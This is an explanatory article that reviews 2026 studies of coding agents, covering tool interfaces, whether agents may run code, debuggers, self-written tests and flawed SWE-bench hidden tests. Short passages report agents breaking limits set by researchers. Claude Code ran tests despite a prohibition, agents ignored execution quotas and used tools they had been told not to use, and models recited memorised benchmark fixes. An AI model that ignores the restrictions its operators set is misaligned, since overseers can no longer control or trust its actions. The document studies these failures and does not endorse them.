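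The link between slips and consistency is still an inference, because the researchers compared whole interfaces and did not vary the number of errors alone. The SWE-agent linter experiment is more direct because it removed only the linter. The agent then resolved 45 of the 300 tasks instead of 54. Broken edits were common with GPT-4 Turbo, and the linter rejected at least one in just over half of the model's runs on the full SWE-bench. They also tended to come one after another. An attempted edit had a 90.5 percent chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2 percent chance after one rejection.

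A syntax check is a very weak validator, however. It keeps the agent from building on a file that cannot run, but it doesn't test whether the repair is right. In the shop, it would reject `if total >= 100`, which lacks its final colon, but accept `if total <= 100:`, which gives the discount to the wrong customers.

### Wider reading, but much the same patches

Plain-language search was the only interface that led all three models to read more varied sets of files across separate runs of the same task. This is probably because the models phrased their plain-language queries in many different ways, whereas with a shell they tended to repeat similar `grep` patterns across runs.

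To find out whether the additional files were useful, Xu and colleagues called a file relevant if agents had read it in at least three successful runs with every interface. Human annotators who judged 619 file reads mostly agreed with this rule. Models with plain-language search read 10 to 11 percent more of the relevant files than models with only a shell, but they also read more irrelevant ones. For Claude, the share of its reading that was relevant fell from 92 to 82 percent. The rule can identify relevant files only in tasks that agents solved repeatedly with every interface, so it provides little information about the hardest tasks, where finding an overlooked file might matter most.

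The wider reading hardly changed the patches, which were about as similar to one another as before. In the shop, an agent that reads more files is more likely to open `invoices.py`, but it still has to work out how the `+ 1` there affects its repair.

A dedicated search tool can be worse than none. Yang and colleagues tried a version of SWE-agent that showed search results one at a time, as many text editors do. The model tended to step through every match until it used up its budget or its context window. It resolved 12.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 15.7 percent when it had only the shell's own search commands.

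### Why Python blocks use fewer tokens

Xu and colleagues report that the Python interface needed 41.6 percent fewer steps and 56.3 percent fewer tokens than the shell. The first figure overstates the typical saving in steps, which their breakdown by model puts at 40 percent for Qwen3-Coder, 28 percent for Kimi and 31 percent for Claude. These percentages are rough, because the paper gives two different average step counts for the shell runs, such as 77 and 64 for Qwen3-Coder.

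Fewer steps save tokens because the scaffold resends the history with every call to the model. Take a run of ten steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the history. Leaving aside the original prompt, the first call resends nothing, the second 1,000 tokens and the tenth 9,000, for a total of 45,000. If the agent packs the same work into five steps of 2,000 tokens each, the total is 0 + 2,000 + 4,000 + 6,000 + 8,000, or 20,000. The agent has written and read just as much, but the scaffold has resent less than half as many tokens. (The saving in money is smaller where the provider charges less for text it has already processed.)

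This is close to what happened with Qwen3-Coder and Kimi. With Python, they wrote slightly less and read slightly more output, but took far fewer steps. A single block of Python could find a file, change it and run it.

Claude also saved tokens with Python by testing its edits sooner. With only a shell, it often rewrote the same file several times before running anything, so each new version was a guess about what was wrong with the last. With Python, it more often edited and ran the code in the same block. Python made early checks more convenient, though it didn't give Claude any new way to check its work.

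The savings came with some loss of consistency. With Python, pass^5 was lower than with the shell for all three models, and for Qwen3-Coder it fell from 0.046 to 0.016.

The stronger models, Kimi and Claude, often combine several operations in one shell command. Named tools split these into separate steps, which made Kimi's runs 5 percent longer and Claude's 8 percent longer. Both models used 20 percent more input tokens for a small gain in consistency. Qwen3-Coder rarely combined operations, and it wasted fewer steps on errors with named tools, so its input tokens fell by 32 percent.

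### Tools for taking notes

The hypothesis tracker and the scratchpad had little effect. Xu and colleagues found that much of the wording in scratchpad entries matched the reasoning that the same models had written without a scratchpad. The hypothesis tracker was meant to encourage models to consider competing explanations of a bug, but in most runs the model did not use it or recorded only one hypothesis.

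This is unsurprising, because both tools return only what the model has just written. If the model in the shop records that the comparison leaves out 100, the tracker confirms that it has stored the sentence, and the model learns nothing about whether the sentence is true. The result applies to these simple tools, and a scaffold that forced the agent to test each hypothesis might do better.

### One code-execution tool for everything

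Yang, Yu and Desell tested a similar restriction on two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, under three conditions. In the first, the agents had their usual tools. In the second, they had a shell and some tools for browsing files, but no editing tools. In the third, they had only `execute_code`, which ran Python and shell code in a session that stayed open between calls.

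The agents worked on 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 computation tasks, which required them to produce a result such as a processed dataset. Each agent attempted every task three times in each condition. The table compares `execute_code` with the cheaper of the other two conditions.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
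| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the changes in pass rate was statistically significant. On 74 percent of SWE-bench tasks, Claude Code got the same result in all nine attempts, and Codex did so on 79 percent. Whether an agent solved a task depended mostly on the task and much less on the tools.

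The costs differed for reasons specific to each agent. On SWE-bench, Codex made 17.1 tool calls per run with `execute_code` and 22.9 with its usual tools, because one script could do several lookups. Codex also wrote scripts that printed only what it needed. The largest outputs from `execute_code` were less than half as long as those from its usual command tool, which sometimes returned about 40,000 characters.

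Claude Code, by contrast, had to write a small program for every edit that its Edit tool could have made directly. Its output on SWE-bench grew by 40 percent, with the largest increases on the tasks that needed the most editing. Much of the extra cost came from runs that failed anyway. On the 49 tasks that Claude Code usually solved in all three conditions, `execute_code` cost only 4.1 percent more.

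Xu and colleagues saw Claude save tokens with Python, and the two studies may seem to disagree about Claude because they used different versions of the model, different scaffolds and different baselines. The baseline was a bare shell in one study and Claude Code's full set of tools in the other. Code execution seems to use few tokens compared with a shell in which the model keeps rewriting whole files, but it looks less attractive next to a good editing tool.

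Codex also may not have followed the restriction strictly. Claude Code has a setting that disables tools, but Codex had no such setting for its patch tool, so Yang, Yu and Desell told Codex in the prompt not to use it. Their audit found that fewer than 1 percent of the recorded events in Codex's runs broke this rule, but the audit would not catch every way around it.

### The scaffold can matter more than the interface

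All of these comparisons keep the scaffold fixed. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) varies it, testing seven scaffolds and five models on a single task. The agent had to find an issue on GitHub, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The researchers then inspected the repository instead of relying on the agent's report.

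With only command-line tools, the median completed run used 14,660 input tokens in a small scaffold called Pi, 82,378 in Codex and 410,797 in Claude Code. The 28-fold difference between Pi and Claude Code is uncertain because Claude Code completed only two such runs and the scaffolds did not all use the same models. But token use also differed widely between scaffolds running the same model. An open model with 27 billion parameters completed the job with 17,416 tokens in a scaffold called Tau and 306,490 in one called qwen-code. Large scaffolds resend long instructions and many tool descriptions with each call, whether or not the job needs them.

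Alier Forment and colleagues set out to compare the command line with tools from an MCP server but reached no conclusion on that question. In 13 matched pairs, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Repeats of the same run typically differed by a factor of 1.5, so most of these ratios could be due to chance.

Agents often did not use the interface they were supposed to use. In an earlier round of 21 runs with MCP tools attached, the agent used only those tools in six. Telling the agent which interface to use made little difference. Removing the login details for the alternative worked much better, although some agents still mixed in other tools. Anyone comparing interfaces therefore needs to check which tools the agent called, not only which ones it had.

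The job was a short routine with a supplied patch, so it shows what a scaffold costs but hardly tests whether an agent can find and fix a bug. Compared with the savings in the other studies, the result suggests that a team may save more by using a smaller scaffold than by improving the tools in a large one.

### Tools that add information

Studies that match capabilities across interfaces cannot show whether a new source of information would help an agent, and Xu and colleagues deliberately excluded such sources. The similar resolve rates across their interfaces mean that repackaging a shell did not help the models solve many more tasks. An index of the code's meaning, a language server or a validator with rules from the software's own field might still improve correctness.

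The effect of an interface is often hard to separate from the effect of the information it brings. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compares a shell with a set of named tools, but the named tools also require the agent to read a file before changing it, and they run diagnostics automatically after certain edits. An agent with a shell could run the same diagnostics, but it would have to decide to. If the named tools do better, the cause could be the interface itself, the reading requirement or the automatic diagnostics. The paper therefore attributes its result to the whole package.

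The rule that the shop's checkout and invoice must agree is an example of added information. Someone had to write it, and repackaging the shell would not give it to the agent.

To measure how much such information helps, researchers would have to reverse Xu and colleagues' design by keeping the interface fixed and changing the implementation. For instance, they could give two agents a `find_references` tool with the same description and output format, but answer one agent's calls with a text search and the other's with a language server.

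## Repair agents with and without permission to run code

Researchers can also measure the value of a source of information by removing it and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with code execution in *To Run or Not to Run*. Their agents could always search, read and edit a project, but in some conditions they could not run its tests or scripts. Resolve rates hardly fell without execution. This seems to be largely because the tests the agents chose to run often passed even when the patch was wrong.

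### How often agents run tests

Before the experiment, Lin and colleagues counted test runs in 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench Lite and Verified, covering four scaffolds and twelve models. Agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, but mini-swe-agent with GPT-5.2 averaged only 2.0 runs, while OpenHands, another open-source scaffold, averaged 18.7 with Claude Sonnet 4. The model accounts for much of this difference, since OpenHands averaged only 4.1 runs with GPT-5.

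About 58 percent of the test runs passed, and late runs passed more often than early ones. For OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pass rate rose from 42 percent in the first third of the conversation to 72 percent in the last third. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents come to understand the problem better and run more targeted tests. But the pass rate would rise even if agents learned nothing from the tests, because an agent often begins by reproducing the bug. Its early tests should therefore fail, and the same tests pass once it has changed the code. We can't distinguish these explanations using the public records, because every agent in them was free to run code.

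### Two hundred tasks under five rules

The experiment used the first 100 tasks in Lite and the first 100 in Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with the much weaker model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted each task once under each of five rules, for a total of 3,000 attempts:

- **Prohibited.** The prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers did not install the packages that the project needs. Commands such as `grep` and simple Python calculations still worked.
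- **Quota of one** and **quota of three.** The agent had one or three points to spend. A test run cost one point and a script 0.3.
- **Budget-guided.** The agent could run anything, but the prompt asked it to keep the cost in mind.
- **Unrestricted.** The prompt set no limits on execution.

The table compares the two extremes. The last two columns show how much the agent saved when it could not run code.

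| Agent | Tasks | Resolved, prohibited | Resolved, unrestricted | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% | 48% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% | 54% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 73% | 14% | 8% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 6% | 26% | 43% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 14% | 68% | 67% |

Permission to run code raised the two commercial agents' scores by an average of 1.25 points. Claude Code used more than twice as many tokens when it could run code. Codex's token use rose little, because it ran tests only about three times per task even when it was free to run them, and used most of its roughly half a million tokens on other things. Teams that don't let agents run code also avoid maintaining a working environment for every project.

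The quotas are harder to interpret because two of the agents ignored them. With a quota of one test run, Claude Code still started more than six per task. OpenCode had its best results with that quota, resolving 14 percent of the Lite tasks and 17 percent of the Verified ones. Lin and colleagues attribute these results to a single well-chosen run, but their counts contradict this, because OpenCode started 11 to 13 test runs per task with the quota, about as many as without it. It did submit a patch more often with the quota, on 74 of the 100 Lite tasks instead of 50, but it is unclear why.

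### No clear difference, but not proof of equality

None of the six differences in resolve rate is statistically significant under McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two outcomes differ. On Verified, Claude Code solved nine tasks only with execution and six only without it, a split that chance alone can easily produce.

A non-significant difference does not show that two conditions are equal, since a small experiment can miss a real effect. Lin and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points, their chosen margin, in either direction. Only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified, met this standard. It did so narrowly, with a 90 percent confidence interval from a 0.8-point loss with execution to a 4.8-point gain. For Claude Code on Verified, a standard calculation from the 15 tasks with differing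 outcomes gives an interval from roughly a 3-point loss to a 9-point gain. Lin and colleagues say that 100 tasks per comparison are too few to demonstrate equivalence formally. That is a fair explanation, but execution could still have a benefit large enough that many teams would pay for it.

Claude Code also did not fully obey the prohibition. It started almost 0.8 test runs per task. Missing packages stopped some of them, but nearly 0.4 per task returned a usable pass or fail. The researchers then repeated its Verified tasks with a setting that blocked `pytest` and other commands that execute code. Claude Code resolved 63 percent, compared with 67 percent when unrestricted. With execution blocked, the gap was 4 points instead of 3, so disobedience does not explain why it was small.

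### What a passing test told the agents

Running code can help an agent find a bug and check the repair, but finding the bug was rarely the hard part. On the tasks that Claude Code solved both with and without permission to run code, it edited at least one of the right files 97 percent of the time with permission and 98 percent without. When allowed to run code, it did so before its first edit in 55 percent of these tasks, and about half of those early runs returned nothing that pointed to the faulty code.

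A more serious weakness was that agents often saw their own tests pass after an edit, even though the repair failed the hidden tests. Lin and colleagues examined tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution. Among the failures in which the agent ran any test after editing, at least one run passed in 65 of 80 cases for Claude Code (81 percent) and in all 52 for Codex.

The percentages are less exact than they look. A single pass at any point counts, even if it came before a later edit or from a test unrelated to the bug. The paper's failure totals are also inconsistent. This count starts from 84 for Claude Code and 55 for Codex, but another table lists 58 and 48.

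Comparing individual runs supports the same conclusion. For Claude Code, 49 percent of the test runs after an edit passed on tasks it solved, and 41 percent on tasks it failed. For Codex, the figures were 52 and 56 percent, so passes were slightly more common when the patch was wrong. Many of the runs that didn't pass were environment failures. OpenCode's tests were just as uninformative because they rarely passed, succeeding about 5 percent of the time on both solved and failed tasks.

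### How much a pass should raise confidence

An agent, or a person reading its report, can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a pass should raise their confidence that a patch is correct. The calculation needs both the share of correct patches that pass and the share of incorrect patches that pass. Lin and colleagues report the share for correct patches only for individual runs, so the rates below are assumptions for illustration.

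Assume that 65 percent of an agent's patches are right, that right patches pass the agent's tests 95 percent of the time, and that wrong patches pass 90 percent of the time. Then

P(right | pass) = (0.65 × 0.95) / (0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.90) ≈ 0.66

Of 2,000 patches, 1,300 are right, and 1,235 of those pass. The other 700 are wrong, and 630 of those pass. A patch that passes is therefore right in 1,235 of 1,865 cases, or 66 percent, compared with 65 percent before the agent ran anything.

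If wrong patches instead pass only 10 percent of the time, 1,235 right patches still pass but only 70 wrong ones do, so about 95 percent of the patches that pass are right. The improvement comes entirely from wrong patches failing more often. A test that right patches almost always pass may still be worthless if wrong patches pass it too.

The tests also limit how much an agent can gain by revising its work. With the weak tests, 70 of the 700 wrong patches fail. If the agent repaired all 70 and broke nothing else, its resolve rate would rise only from 65 to 68.5 percent. With the strong tests, 630 wrong patches fail, so the rate could rise to 96.5 percent. A gain of a few points from unlimited execution is about what weak tests would produce.

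If this account is right, better tests should raise resolve rates even when the agent's access to execution stays the same. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) provides some support. Its agent resolved 61 percent of a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks when it wrote and ran tests without first reasoning through the code, and 68 percent when it first worked out which inputs to try and what the correct outputs should be.

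### Described bugs and remembered fixes

SWE-bench tasks may also need less execution than ordinary debugging. Each begins with a written issue, so somebody has usually run the program already and described what went wrong. For example, the pylint request about type hints, which OpenAI reproduces, includes sample code, the current behaviour and the expected output. Many of the repairs were also simple, and between 54 and 66 percent of the commercial agents' attempts in the two extreme conditions needed only one edit.

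Lin and colleagues tested whether execution helps more with complicated bugs, measuring complexity by the number of separate places the developers' fix changes. They found no such pattern and call the idea refuted. On the 13 Verified tasks with four or more changed places, Claude Code even did better without execution, solving six (46 percent) against three (23 percent) with it, but 13 tasks are too few to refute the idea.

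Memory is another possible explanation, because a model that remembers a fix has no need to run the program. OpenAI tried to get models to recite details of Verified tasks. GPT-5.2, the model behind Codex in Lin and colleagues' experiment, reproduced the exact fix for a Django issue from a fragment of its description. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another from the task's identifier alone. In a third case, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for and which running tests in the old repository could not have revealed. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

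Lin and colleagues reply that an agent reciting a fix would write the same patch whether or not it could run code. The two patches were identical for 24 percent of Claude Code's tasks, 14 percent of OpenCode's and 1 percent of Codex's, so word-for-word recitation is unlikely to explain most of the results. But the `edit_only` case shows that a model can benefit from remembering a fix without copying it.

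They also point out that OpenCode's model finished training before Verified appeared, and that execution made no difference to it either. This reply is weaker because Verified is a selection from the older SWE-bench, whose fixes were already public, so the model may have seen them anyway. The agent also solves about one task in ten, which leaves little room for a difference to show. Repeating the experiment on issues newer than the models would be a better test.

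### Faulty hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified

Lin and colleagues count a patch as wrong if it fails the hidden tests. But hidden tests can fail correct patches and pass wrong ones, and several audits in 2026 measured how often this happens in Verified.

Some tests reject correct patches. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Tests in 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks required a particular implementation, and tests in 18.8 percent checked for features that the issue did not mention. For example, one task comes from a change that fixed three problems in a function of SymPy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of the problems, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because models struggled with them, so the rate does not apply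 to the benchmark's other 362 tasks. The flawed tasks, about 82 in total, still make up 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) measured the effect on published patches by loosening requirements that the issue had not stated and regrading failed patches. In one group of tasks, 61 percent of the failed patches that had broken no existing feature now passed.

These flaws directly affect the result about self-validation. When an agent's own tests pass and the hidden tests fail, the agent's tests may be right. Lin and colleagues examined tasks that an agent had failed twice, much like the tasks in OpenAI's audit, so flawed tests are probably common among them. The share of wrong patches that had passed self-validation could therefore be lower than 81 to 100 percent, and the paper provides no way to tell how much lower.

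Other tests accept wrong patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for about half of the Verified tasks. The new tests rejected 19.78 percent of the patches from the top 30 agents that had previously passed, and lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. Stronger tests can also be unfair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the developers' own fix.

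*SWE-Proof* (2026) found that 26.8 percent of passing patches failed further tests that the developers' fix passed. Because this method treats the developers' fix as the standard, it could count an acceptable alternative as wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used human judgement instead. Its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would not accept about half of the test-passing patches from agents of 2024 and 2025. Acceptance is a higher standard than correctness, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human developer would.

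When hidden tests accept wrong patches, they make running code look less useful than it is, but a rough calculation suggests the effect is modest. Suppose 65 of 100 patches pass the hidden tests and 13 of those, a fifth, are wrong. If the 35 rejected patches are all wrong too, there are 48 wrong patches, of which 27 percent passed. If running code lets the agent correct four of the 48, about one of the four would have passed anyway, so the resolve rate rises by 3 points instead of 4. Errors of this size would not hide a large benefit unless running code mostly corrected faults that the hidden tests do not cover.

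### Where reading the code is not enough

Newer models can find many bugs without running any code. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 610 single-line faults inserted into short solutions to programming puzzles. Agents running on Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 found 98.2 to 99.9 percent of the faults from the code and the problem description alone. The researchers then rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour, for instance by renaming variables or adding double negations, to make the code look less like the models' training data. The agents still found 96.7 to 99.9 percent.

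When the prompt urged the agents to run the code, Luna 6's accuracy on the rewritten programs rose from 96.7 to 98.8 percent and Qwen 3.8's from 97.9 to 99.2, while Sol 6.1 already made almost no errors. The agents also used 15 to 27 times as many tokens. In an earlier experiment that Daxerer and colleagues cite, tools for running and debugging code raised the repair rate of an older model, Qwen 3.6, on disguised puzzle programs from 78.0 to 94.8 percent, but raised GPT-5.4's only from 91.3 to 91.7.

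Large projects are harder to follow than a puzzle solution of 10 or 20 lines, which fits on one screen and has a description that specifies exactly what it should do. Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, asked models 480 questions about what happens when tests run in 12 real Python projects. The models did better on behaviour within a small piece of code, such as a simple loop, but struggled to follow data through a program, trace calls between functions and work out exact values. The `+ 1` in the shop's `invoices.py` is a small example of these difficulties.

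Running the software should also matter more when nobody has described the bug. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) contains 200 tasks in which agents find and fix faults in real web applications after an open-ended request. The best of 15 agents passed 59.0 percent. All five agents tested with a detailed description of the bug passed about 96 percent. These results show how much a detailed bug report helps, but the benchmark does not compare agents with and without execution.

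Rust projects provide weaker evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) found that the best combination of agent and model failed to reproduce the bug in 44.5 percent of tasks and solved none of those. Agents may need to reproduce a bug to fix it, or bugs that are hard to reproduce may also be hard to fix. Lin and colleagues limit their claim to SWE-bench-style repairs. They expect execution to help with slow programs, which need timing, and with some security flaws.

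### Debuggers as tools

A debugger pauses a running program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, shows the values of its variables, and lets the user move forward one line at a time. If the agent in the shop pauses inside `discount_percent` while the program prepares an invoice for 99 euros, it sees that `total` is 100, and the list of active calls shows that the call came through `invoices.py`. With only a shell, it could get the same information by adding a print statement, but it would have to guess where to put it.

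In *Debug2Fix*, Garg and Huang (2026) gave agents a debugger for Java and Python. One of their examples is a crash in Faker, a library that generates fake data. A user asked for a random date up to a week ago, and the program failed with an empty-range error. An agent without the debugger repeatedly added print statements, then rewrote the test and submitted a wrong fix. The agent with the debugger found that the function `_safe_now()` returned 1 January 1970 instead of the current time.

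In Debug2Fix, the main agent uses the debugger through a subagent, which is a second copy of the model. The main agent sends a question, such as what value a variable has at a certain line, and the subagent runs the debugger and returns an answer with the values it observed. In the strictest version, the scaffold also locks the editing tools until the main agent has sent at least one question. Garg and Huang tested the design on 186 bugs from GitBug-Java, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. The table shows the percentage fixed.

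| Setup | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 60.2 | 71.0 | 75.7 |
| Main agent operates the debugger | 60.8 | 70.4 | 64.5 |
| Subagent operates the debugger | 64.0 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Subagent, with editing locked until first use | 73.1 | 82.3 | 85.5 |

These gains of 10 to 13 points are much larger than any Lin and colleagues found, but they don't measure the effect of permission to run code, because every agent in the table, including those in the first row, could run code in a shell. The best setup adds a debugger, a second model with its own context, instructions to investigate before editing, and a lock that enforces those instructions. It almost tripled GPT-5's total token use. Garg and Huang did not test a subagent that had to investigate with ordinary shell commands, so the debugger may account for only part of the gains.

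With the editing tools left unlocked on 400 Python tasks from SWE-bench Live, GPT-5 consulted the subagent on 61 percent of tasks and its resolve rate rose by 5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consulted it on 8 percent and gained less than one point. Even an agent that uses the debugger may not benefit. Among 50 of GPT-5's failures on the Java bugs, the debugger could not start in 18, mostly because the project would not build or its tests would not run. In another 17, the subagent answered correctly but the main agent still wrote a wrong fix.

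In *Pdb or Not to Be*, Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) isolated the debugger's effect more carefully. They ran two open models three times on all 500 Verified tasks, and every agent could read and run the grading tests. With a shell, both models resolved 56.7 percent of the tasks. When a Python debugger replaced the shell, GPT-OSS-120B fell to 40.3 percent and Nemotron-3-Ultra to 49.6 percent. With both tools, they resolved 57.9 and 58.1 percent, only slightly more than with the shell alone. The models may have had far more practice with shells than with debuggers, so training could change the result.

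The debugger might still be worth having if it solved different bugs from the shell. To find out, Magnuson and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds when one uses the shell and the other the debugger. If the shell agent solved a task in a of its three runs and the debugger agent in b, the estimate is

1 − (3 − a)(3 − b) / 9

With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, both attempts fail in 1 × 2 of the 9 possible pairs, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 percent. Averaged over all tasks, mixed pairs succeeded about 60 percent of the time with either model. Two shell attempts succeeded more often, 62.7 percent of the time with Nemotron and 64.7 percent with GPT-OSS.

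Their pilot study also shows that a single run per task can mislead. Nemotron scored 57.0 percent with the debugger and 55.6 percent with the shell in the pilot, but in the full study it scored 7 points lower with the debugger than with the shell. The pilot also included two setups modelled on Debug2Fix, and neither beat the shell with either model. Lin and colleagues, too, ran each agent only once per task and rule, so repeated runs could easily change their differences of 1 to 4 points.

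Debuggers may suit agents poorly because they were designed for people. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) argues that agents need summaries of a program's state instead of line-by-line control. In Daxerer and colleagues' experiment, agents that could choose whether to use the interactive debugger opened it in at most 6.2 percent of their runs on the rewritten programs. When they needed evidence, they mostly wrote a short script that called the function with inputs they chose. Luna 6 gained 1.5 points this way and Qwen 3.8 gained 1.3, which was most of what they gained when the prompt urged them to use the debugging tools.

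## Tests that agents write for themselves

Being able to run code helps an agent little unless it has something informative to run. A project's existing tests usually pass despite the reported bug, so many agents write new ones. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified to find out how often agents write tests and whether they solve more tasks when they do.

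### Six models, one shell

Every agent ran in mini-swe-agent, whose only tool is a shell. The standard prompt includes advice to test edge cases (unusual inputs at the limits of what the code must handle) and otherwise leaves testing up to the model. Chen and colleagues took 3,000 of the runs from a public leaderboard, one for each of six models on each of the 500 tasks.

| Model | Tasks with new test files | Tasks solved |
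|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 12 of 500 tasks but solved almost as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for nearly every task and solved far fewer. The six models compared differ in much more than their testing habits, so this correlation can't show that the tests were useless.

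Within a single model, writing tests is also only weakly linked to solving the task. Claude wrote test files in 84.9 percent of the tasks it solved and 79.7 percent of those it failed, and for Kimi the two figures were almost equal. Agents ran their new test files an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they solved. Hard tasks give an agent more to investigate, so this difference doesn't mean that running tests does harm.

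The count also misses some checking because it covers only Python files with names like `test_discount.py`. A model that tries its repair in a one-line command, or runs the project's own tests, appears to have written no tests. GPT-5.2 did run some tests in this scaffold, about two per task by Lin and colleagues' count.

### Printed values and assertions

An assertion is a statement that stops the program with an error unless a condition holds. The test files from the five models other than GPT-5.2 contained 8,796 assertions and 44,196 statements that print a value, a ratio of about one to five. Three lines for the shop show the difference:

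```
result = discount_percent(100)
print(result)
assert result == 10
```

With the shop's original code, `result` is 0. The second line prints 0 and the program continues. If the file ended there, the exit code would indicate success, and the agent would have to notice that 0 is the wrong number. The third line stops the program with an `AssertionError` and an exit code of 1. It will stop the program again if a later edit brings the bug back, whether or not anyone reads the output.

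The one advantage of a print statement is that the agent can write it before knowing the right answer. Between 70 and 78 percent of the printed values were results, intermediate values or fields of an object, so the agents probably wrote many of these "test files" to inspect the program rather than to check the repair.

More than half of each model's assertions checked for one exact value, as the third line does. The agent had to work out that value itself.

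### Asking for more tests, or fewer

For the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to ask GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro for at least one new test file per task and to tell Kimi and DeepSeek not to write any new test files or scripts.

| Model | Request | Tasks where the agent switched as asked | Change in tasks solved, of 500 | 95% interval, in points | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
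| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 0 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | −5 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% (not significant) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No new tests | 68.0% | −13 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | No new tests | 74.6% | −9 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

Gemini switched to writing tests in only 36.8 percent of tasks because it had already written test files in 310 of the 500 without being asked. When asked, it wrote them in 184 of the other 190.

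None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant, but costs changed clearly for three of the four models. This is better evidence than the comparison across models, because the same model faced the same tasks and only the request was meant to differ. But the request covered only new test files, so an agent told to write none could still run the project's tests or try an input in the shell. Some of the public runs also used an older version of the scaffold or a different provider, so Chen and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the prompts alone.

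Each condition was run only once per task, so chance could have affected the results considerably. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks under each prompt, but switching prompts turned 27 successes into failures and 27 failures into successes. Kimi and DeepSeek both solved fewer tasks when told not to write tests, losing 113 between them and gaining 91. That difference could be due to chance or to a real benefit of a few percentage points from writing tests. Kimi did use about twice as many input tokens when it was free to write tests.

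### Why an agent's test repeats its mistakes

An agent usually bases its code and its test on the same interpretation of the request. Suppose a shop gives 10 percent off larger baskets, and the owner asks for an additional 5 euros off for members. The agent subtracts the percentage first, so a member pays 85 euros for a 100-euro basket, and it writes `assert member_price(100) == 85`. The test passes, but the owner meant the 5 euros to come off first. The correct price is 95 euros, because that is too little to qualify for the percentage discount.

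The test would have caught a slip, such as dividing by 10 instead of 100, but not the misunderstanding that produced the 85. This may be a large part of why so many of the failed patches in Lin and colleagues' experiment had passed the agents' own tests.

In *agentic testing*, Luu describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol to implement Zstd, a compression format, from its published specification. Zstd writes some of its data in one order and reads it in the reverse order. One agent listed this reversal as a risk, worked it out a second time, reviewed its code and wrote a test. The test data happened to be the same forwards and backwards, so code that had the order wrong still passed.

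Agents' tests often seem to contain wrong expected values. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to expose 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries, with the documentation as their only guide to correct behaviour. They examined a sample of the failures in which agents had written ordinary tests with fixed inputs, and found that the expected value was wrong in 59 percent of them.

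A test's oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends three kinds of test whose oracle need not be the agent's own prediction of the answer. Osmani also says that Claude writes and reviews about 90 percent of the team's code, and that a separate grader raised task success by up to 10 points. Both are Anthropic's internal figures about its own product, and the 10-point gain is the best case from tests on generating structured files.

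### End-to-end tests

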